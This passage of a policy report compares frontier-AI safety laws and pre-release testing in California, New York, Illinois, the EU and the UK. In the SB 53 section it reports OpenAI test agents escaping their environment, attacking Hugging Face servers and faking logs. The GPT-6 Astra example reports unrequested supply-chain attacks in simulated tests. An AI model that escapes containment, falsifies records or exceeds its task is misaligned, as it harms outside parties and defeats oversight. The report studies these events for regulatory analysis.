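The New York office can also write rules to carry out the law, a broad power that California did not give its emergency office. The rules could specify more closely what a developer's documents must contain. Large developers fund the office in proportion to their share, which gives it a source of money outside the state's general budget.

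### Following a framework and passing a test

Both states require a developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them, but not to pass a test set by the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

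The law gives companies a reason to write vague promises in their frameworks. Suppose two large developers find that their models help untrained people complete most steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. One has promised in its framework not to release any model with that result, while the other has promised only to "consider expert advice" about biological risks. If both release their models, the first has broken the law, but the second, having taken some advice, probably has not.

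A developer can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, but the law does not require it to wait before acting on the new version. A developer with a worrying test result could therefore loosen the framework's limit, release the model and explain the change afterwards.

A published framework is more useful than a private policy because outsiders can compare companies and notice when one weakens a limit. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who report specific and substantial dangers. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its promises. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney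 general's suspicions.

### Who checks the developer

Mandatory outside evaluation would reduce this problem, and legislators tried several times to require it. California's legislature first passed such a requirement in SB 1047, an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener that included annual third-party audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight members of Congress from California called the dangers "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill in September 2024.

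Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first had no audit requirement. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual third-party audits, to start in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The law requires large developers to disclose to what extent they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to involve any.

New York also dropped its requirement for an annual independent audit, though accounts differ on when. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit among the terms of the act that Hochul signed in December 2025, but CSIS reports that the signed text no longer contained it. The amended law, which takes effect in January, does not require an audit.

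Illinois kept the requirement for third-party evaluation when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. Like the other two laws, SB 315 relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS calls third-party evaluation a "hard obligation" in the Illinois law, so a developer cannot comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluator. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework may only confirm that it followed a weak framework. To find out whether the model is dangerous, the auditor would need access to the model and a standard for judging the results.

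CSIS compared six state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of international commitments that companies made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and some public disclosure. CSIS found that state bills close to existing industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. This helps explain why the audit clauses were so likely to be dropped. Illinois is a partial exception, since it went beyond what California and New York could agree on.

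### California's laws on auditors

An audit requirement is of little use if the auditor lacks skill or depends on the company it audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that address this problem, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state starting in 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have financial interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company within the previous 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials.

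Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but a company may want an audit because one can reduce its legal liability for harm. Nine days later, Newsom ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts for stronger measures.

### The first year of SB 53

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

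That could happen because of how a critical safety incident is defined. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it comes from an event on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to avoid monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents' activity logs were fake, so a lawyer could argue that this category applied, but the emergency office did not take that view. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have led to an earlier report, because New York uses the same definition.

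Outside researchers investigated the attack, but OpenAI decided what they could examine. They saw records from 18 days and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes the bill would have covered the incident. Nobody can test that claim now, but compulsory audits would at least have given an outsider a reason to examine the safeguards beforehand. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

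*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favourable, describing SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write lasting technical rules. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and the government checks their claims. The report finds that, a year after the law passed, some risks once considered hypothetical, including unauthorised access to outside databases, are now documented. It concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

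That conclusion fits the Hugging Face case, where the reporting rule produced no report. The study is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, so it is weaker evidence on whether companies have complied. Since the study, one author has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the subject.

On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would change the law's approach. The state would set baseline standards and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown, which would revive part of SB 1047. The podcast host Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these are proposals to a legislature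 that returns on 7 December, and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue them.

### Why developers prefer federal testing

OpenAI accepts parts of the state approach but wants the federal government to test models. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praises California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws and supports independent audits. But Lehane argues that federal experts have access to classified systems and technical resources that no state can fully match, and that states should not make national security decisions for the whole country. Lehane also says that different rules in each state would take money and staff away from safety work, and that a single, repeatable process would get new models to government and infrastructure defenders sooner.

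Trade groups put more weight on cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state definitions burden smaller businesses in particular (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is reasonable for many AI laws but weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

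The case for federal expertise is better, but it supports giving the federal government the technical work, not ending the states' disclosure rules. Federal testing is still voluntary, so if Congress overrode the state laws without making testing compulsory, developers would have fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

### The example model under state law

The example model's developer counts as a large frontier developer in California because it trained the model with 2×10^26 FLOP of compute and has more than $500 million in revenue. Before launch, it must have a published framework and carry out the assessments it committed to in that framework. It must publish a summary of the results by launch day, but it doesn't need state approval. If the launch falls in January 2027, New York's law also applies, and the developer must file its disclosure statement there before launch. In Illinois,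 it would also need an outside evaluation once that requirement takes effect.

If the model did badly, the developer's own framework would determine the consequence. If the developer had firmly promised not to release such a model, launching it would be a violation, with a maximum penalty in California of $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of the developer's annual revenue. A vaguer promise might allow the launch with a few more safeguards.

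Publishing the weights also counts as deployment under SB 53, because the definition includes making a model available for copying and modification. But if the developer has already reported on the hosted version, the law does not clearly require a second report for the same model. The law does require a new report for a "substantially modified" version, but the developer sets the criteria for substantial modification in its own framework. A developer could therefore publish the weights without separately testing what users could do after removing the model's refusals, unless it had promised to run such tests.

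## The European Union's industrial plans and the AI Act

The AI Act, a law the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them for serious risks. It applies directly in every member state. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published two plans for the AI industry, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy. They cover computing power and the use of AI by European firms, and they refer to the AI Act for the safety of frontier models.

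### What the plans offer developers

The longest section of the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published on 9 April 2025, is about computing power. By then the EU had selected 13 "AI Factories", which combine public supercomputers with data and help for start-ups. The best equipped have up to 25,000 advanced processors. The Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 processors each and hopes to mobilise €20 billion for them. They would train European frontier models and help Europe work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across complex tasks.

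A gigafactory with 100,000 processors could train a model to 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the AI Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models, in just under three days, assuming each processor sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, as in the example model. At the same rate, an AI Factory with 25,000 processors would need less than 12 days. The Commission nevertheless does not require a safety evaluation for access to this computing power.

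"Testing" in the action plan usually means checking that a product works. The EU funds test sites for AI in health, manufacturing, farming, energy and cities, and local advice centres offer small firms a "test before invest" service. One centre helped an Estonian start-up develop machine vision for autonomous ships. These services resemble the quality tests in China's 2018 action plan more than evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

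The plan's last section before the conclusion covers regulation. In it, the European Commission says the AI Act ensures that AI in Europe is safe, but describes the law as "imposing requirements only on high-risk AI applications". These include screening job applicants and controlling medical devices. The plan mentions the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start less than four months later, only in a footnote, so a reader of the main text could conclude that no rules applied specifically to frontier models.

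The Apply AI Strategy followed on 8 October 2025. Only 13.5 percent of EU businesses used AI, and the Commission planned to spend about €1 billion on raising that share in sectors from healthcare to farming. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) also announces a Frontier AI Initiative to bring together leading companies and researchers. The initiative will include competitions to develop open frontier models, and the Commission will give the winners free time on public supercomputers.

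The strategy discusses safety in general terms. The Commission wants European frontier models to have "safety and security as integral features" and plans to support research on safe frontier AI, but it does not require a winning model to pass any test before its developer publishes it. Such a requirement would be especially useful for open models, because nobody can recall them after publication.

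For compliance, the Commission refers developers to the AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose models. Lewis Silkin's *Apply AI* (2025) notes that the strategy contains no further AI legislation. Unlike China's 2017 plan or the American Action Plan, the two European plans could leave out a testing duty because a law already contained one.

### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". Under European Commission guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. The Commission describes systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

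A model can enter the stricter category in two ways. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. It can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk, but the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer therefore needs some test results to be exempted from the duty to test, which makes the rule less circular than one based on capability alone.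 If the Commission still designates the model as posing systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 52* allows the developer to request a reassessment after six months, with new evidence.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of California's and does not depend on revenue, so it can cover a well-funded start-up with no sales. A model just above the threshold may now be well behind the frontier. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Commission can change it without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which Parliament and the member states can block.

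### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 sets out the main duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect "the state of the art", according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, also called red teaming. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

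Article 55 does not specify when the evaluation must take place. The timing appears in Recital 114, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose but impose no duties by themselves. It calls for a model to be evaluated "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with internal or independent external testing as appropriate. A court would probably interpret Article 55 consistently with the recital, because a developer can hardly reduce the risks of placing a model on the market without looking for them beforehand.

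Article 55 sets no passing score, and what counts as "state of the art" changes as evaluators improve their methods. That flexibility suits a new field, but a developer reading only the law would not know which dangers to test for or how long to test.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Developers that do not sign have the same legal duties. Under the last part of *Article 55*, they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless they follow a European harmonised standard. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI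 signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories to the safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer sets levels, defined at least partly by what the model can do, and decides in advance which level is unacceptable. It completes a full risk assessment before placing the model on the EU market. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

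These steps resemble the published frameworks that California and New York require, and they share a weakness because each developer still sets its own limits. But the code is much more specific about the tests. Evaluators should try to bring out the model's full abilities and have suitable access, which can include versions with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, which is about as long as the longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues describe.

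A signatory records the results in a Model Report and explains there why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after launch.

The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the full process, which would cover many small updates. It can also do without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat the lack of outside checks as an additional uncertainty when it judges the risk.

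The exception for developers that search for outside testers and find none is the more worrying of the two. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a developer that offers poor terms may attract none of them. The AI Office can question the search when it reads the report, but the model may already be on sale by then.

The AI Office does not have to approve the model, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer to its report. If the office does not reply, that does not mean it has certified the model as safe. In China, by contrast, the regulator issues a filing number before a chatbot opens to the public. The EU relies on the developer to assess the model honestly, and a developer that does not may face penalties.

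Signatories must also report serious incidents involving their models. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

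| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers, including test results | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | Only if information was insufficient to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request safeguards, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Must be "necessary and appropriate" |
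| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently |

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model for an evaluation, through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This could allow much deeper testing than prompts alone. A developer that refuses can be fined, whereas American evaluators get such access only if the company agrees. Article 92 does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the AI Office must consult a board of member states before starting one.

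The European Commission can request that a developer take a model off the market, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. Article 93 of the AI Act allows officials to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This may be quicker than a recall, particularly if the danger has a simple fix, such as a stronger filter.

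The Commission's public steps so far have been mostly preparatory. On 31 July 2026 it opened a channel through which companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about the model's developer (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have fined a developer or forced a general-purpose model off the market. However, four months is a short time for such a case, and officials can ask for documents without announcing it. The powers have given developers a reason to cooperate, but it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use them.

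### Models used inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. In that period, a model may write software, review legal documents or help to train its successor. If it can evade its developer's control, the danger begins with this internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess such risks, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act does.

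The AI Act arguably covers models that a company uses only internally. It applies to AI systems that a company "puts into service" in the EU, which includes a system's first use by its own developer. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system, except when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points out that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. On this reading, a frontier model that powers a company's internal coding assistant is already on the market.

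IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, however, stresses that the law covers only models placed on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models made and used solely for scientific research and development. Both exclusions are binding, unlike Recital 97. A company could argue that using a model to help design the next one counts as research.

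Whether the AI Act covers a model before release depends largely on whether the Act's research exclusions protect only research on the model or any research done with it. Testing a new model for weaknesses is clearly research on the model. Using a model to write code for a commercial successor fits the exclusions less well, especially the one for purely scientific work. The argument for coverage is stronger still if staff use the model for contracts or recruitment. Location also matters, because a model running in California for staff there may have no connection with the EU until someone in Europe uses its output.

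Pistillo calls it an open question whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. He also notes that the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so its drafters had this kind of use in mind. If internal use does count, the developer must finish its evaluation before staff start to rely on the model, which may be months before the public launch.

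### Does the law hold back the industry?

Critics of the AI Act say it burdens the companies that the EU's plans are supposed to help. The European Commission partly agrees, reporting in its Apply AI Strategy that uncertainty and a lack of guidance are the biggest obstacles to carrying out the law and slow the use of AI. It bases this on feedback from stakeholders, many of them companies with an interest in lighter rules. But the complaint is plausible, since many member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce much of the law.

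This evidence has little bearing on tests of frontier models. The guidelines that the Commission promised as a priority cover which applications are high-risk and how the AI Act fits with older rules on products such as machinery and vehicles. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may struggle with those questions, but it does not have to test whether a frontier model would help someone with nerve agents. The missing national authorities also matter less for frontier models, because the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models.

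Evaluation also costs a frontier developer much less than training. The example model took about 140 million chip-hours to train, which would cost around $280 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A large team of evaluators working for a month would cost a small fraction of that. A delayed launch or the management time spent on reports could cost more than the evaluation itself.

The burden may be heavier for the European developers that the plans are meant to create, because they would have less revenue than OpenAI or Google to cover the same fixed costs. An American company must follow the same rules when it sells in Europe, but it can launch at home first and earn money while it prepares its European documents. That is harder for a European start-up. The Commission could reduce the disadvantage without weakening the tests, for example by paying for outside evaluations of models trained on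 its public supercomputers.

The plans led to a change in the law that mainly delayed duties. In April 2025 the Commission used the action plan to open a consultation on difficulties with the AI Act and ways to simplify it. Later that year it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, and cited both plans in support of an "innovation-friendly" approach. The amendments entered into force in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they postpone the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

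The delays do not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, which had already taken effect, or to the start of enforcement in August 2026. The Commission's updated text of the AI Act marks passages that the Omnibus changed, but none in the articles on evaluating and withdrawing models. EU lawmakers therefore gave companies more time with high-risk applications but kept the testing duty for the most capable models. This suggests that they, at least, did not see that duty as the main obstacle to the industry.

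### The example model under EU law

The example model was trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, twenty times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On 50,000 chips, the training run would have passed the threshold in its first week. The developer knew from its plans that this would happen, so it should have notified the Commission months ago.

Before offering the hosted service in the EU next month, the developer must evaluate the model and reduce the systemic risks it finds. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it also needs outside evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as one of its earlier models that went through the full process. A public call for evaluators could take up most of the month before outside testing began, so a developer that has not started looking will probably miss its launch date. The developer must send its Model Report, or an interim version, by launch day, but it does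 not need a reply before launching.

If the developer skipped the evaluation, the Commission could restrict the model and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent figure is higher only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for a developer not much larger than the example requires would be about €15 million. That is many times California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but small compared with the cost of training. The company would probably worry more about losing access to the EU market.

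Publishing the weights does not exempt the model, because the AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork only if their model poses no systemic risk. The code requires the developer to consider how it releases a model and how easily others can remove its safeguards, so assessing only the hosted service would not be enough. Someone who downloads the weights and removes the refusals would normally take on none of these duties, because under the Commission's guidelines a person who modifies a model usually becomes responsible for it as a provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that would be about 7×10^25 FLOP, far more than anyone needs to remove a refusal.

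## The UK's growth plan and its AI Security Institute

Britain has no law that requires developers to test a frontier model before release, but developers let its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, test many of the leading models before release. British strategies have supported this testing without making it compulsory. In 2024 a new government promised a law on the most powerful models, but had not introduced one by early December 2026.

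### Testing in the strategy documents

Boris Johnson's government published the National AI Strategy in September 2021 as a ten-year plan for AI investment, adoption and governance. It promised a white paper on regulation, work on technical standards and a plan for an AI assurance industry. The strategy said the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously, but it proposed no test for that risk.

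In a March 2023 white paper, ministers left AI to existing regulators, who were to follow five principles. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists them: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. This approach suits a product with a known use. The medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, for example, but no regulator had the job of examining a general-purpose model before it was put to a particular use, and none has it now. At least 13 British regulators deal with AI in some way and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

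Britain's pre-release tests began separately from these documents. Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, around the time of the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mainly a plan for growth. The investor Matt Clifford wrote its 50 recommendations for Keir Starmer's government, most of them on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. He recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, including its research on evaluating models, and invest in assurance tools. He did not recommend giving the institute the power to demand models from developers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute the following month.

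Later updates treated assurance largely as a business opportunity. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a 2025 government roadmap that aimed to professionalise the assurance market and included an £11 million innovation fund. A larger assurance industry would give developers more outside testers to choose from, but it would not require them to hire any.

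### The promised law

Sunak's government said it would legislate only if existing protections were inadequate, ministers had a targeted remedy, and they doubted that all the relevant companies were carrying out their voluntary measures effectively. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes these conditions. Such doubts soon arose, and by May 2024 the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The science committee asked the next government to name the developers that had refused.

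In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the government as drafting legislation.

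The draft never reached Parliament. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark answered by citing the Action Plan and the belief that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Because she said "most", her answer did not rule out a law on frontier models, but she did not announce one in that passage.

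Ministers have not ruled out legislation since Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In a speech three weeks later, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

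On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's account of his appearance, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions one bill, on cybersecurity. The bill would require operators of essential services and data centres to protect themselves better and report serious attacks within 24 hours. These operators are the likely victims of a dangerous model, but the bill would not stop a developer from releasing one.

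### How AISI gets unreleased models

AISI has to negotiate access to each model with its developer, including which version the testers will see, for how long, and whether the safeguards will be on. The testers then report their findings to the developer, which can change the model, strengthen its filters or launch as planned. The institute has more than a hundred technical experts, who test for dangerous capabilities, including loss of control, and for weak safeguards.

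In return, developers get free tests from skilled testers, and a company that has cooperated is in a better position when it talks to ministers. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In May 2026 a speaker answering for the government in the Commons called AISI one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Anthropic's Mythos (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). "Engaged" may mean less than a full test, and access can be very short, as it was with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

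The institute publishes some of its results, research on testing methods, and Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. Sharing a framework makes it easier for one team to repeat another's test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Like CAISI's count of its evaluations, this figure does not show how many problems the developers fixed before launch.

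AISI does not certify models as safe and cannot stop a release. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* that under a voluntary system a developer can withhold a model until after its launch, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when public evaluators judge a model differently from the company.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

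AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September 2026. One test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by first compromising software or a supplier that the target trusts. The Next Web describes the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The testers ran the model in a full simulation, so it could not harm any real system. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. They counted the runs in which the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack against targets outside the scope of its task. Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

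The test therefore covered two dangers together, since the model needed the skill to carry out the attack and also had to exceed its instructions. Astra's rate was more than four and a half times as high, but the increase alone does not show whether Astra was more skilled, more inclined to exceed its instructions, or both. Because the classifiers were off, the rate applies to the model alone and does not estimate how often a customer would see such an attack.

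It is unclear whether AISI's testing changed the release. AISI published the figures on 28 September, weeks after the launch, although OpenAI may have received them privately much earlier. The figures would have given OpenAI a good reason to keep its classifiers on and to watch the model closely when it worked as an agent. But OpenAI did not have to do either, or explain publicly how it had responded.

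### The dispute over American models

While AISI was testing Astra, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. The launch, on 1 September 2026, was for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

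On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

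AISI's test of Astra fits the official's explanation only if American agencies had seen the model first. The stated reason is plausible, because a model that finds weaknesses in software is safest when few people can use it until someone has repaired them. But AISI would also have used its time with the models to look for such weaknesses, so the delay had a drawback for security too.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, and Narayan announced it in London the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

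Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the request also explains why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days. Even 17 days could cover a whole launch, and AISI cannot make up for a missed pre-launch test afterwards.

The White House caused this without a law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a similar case from spring 2026, when the administration asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. The administration had no specific authority to block the model, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". After the June export directive against Anthropic, a developer that received another informal request in September had reason to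 take it seriously.

AISI's access therefore depends on the developer's goodwill and on American policy, neither of which Britain controls. AISI's skill gives the developer and the American government a reason to cooperate, but it did not protect AISI's access in September. Political contacts probably did more than skill to end the dispute, and another government might not have them.

### Cooperation or a law

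Narayan defends the government's approach with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors. He concludes that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. British experience with AI partly supports him. AISI was testing models in 2024, two years before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duty to evaluate them. Regulators also warned MPs in February 2026 that legal powers would not be enough without money and closer cooperation.

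But the example also supports the other side. The Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI has the expertise but needs AI companies' permission to test their models.

Two parliamentary committees want to change this. In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator, because no single body coordinates existing regulators. The committee is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, for instance when officials use AI to profile prisoners. The government missed its deadline to respond and made no commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, which campaigns for such a law.

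The business committee's proposal deals more directly with frontier models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. Developers told its members that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own danger threshold and judges its own models against it. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the recommendations, which would answer all six questions, though some answers still need detail.

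| Question | AISI's present tests | The business committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those that developers agree to share | Systems designated as high-risk |
| Who tests? | AISI, in addition to the developer | Independent evaluators, in addition to the developer |
| When, and with what access? | As each developer agrees | Before deployment and after material changes, with "meaningful access" |
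| Against what standard? | AISI's own tests, with no pass mark | Limits set by ministers on AISI's technical advice |
| What follows a failure? | The developer decides | The regulator could delay, prohibit or suspend the model |
| With what legal force? | None | A statute |

As in the United States, the threat of a blocked launch might make developers less willing to submit models for testing. The committee's separate regulator would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because it would still rely partly on AISI's evidence.

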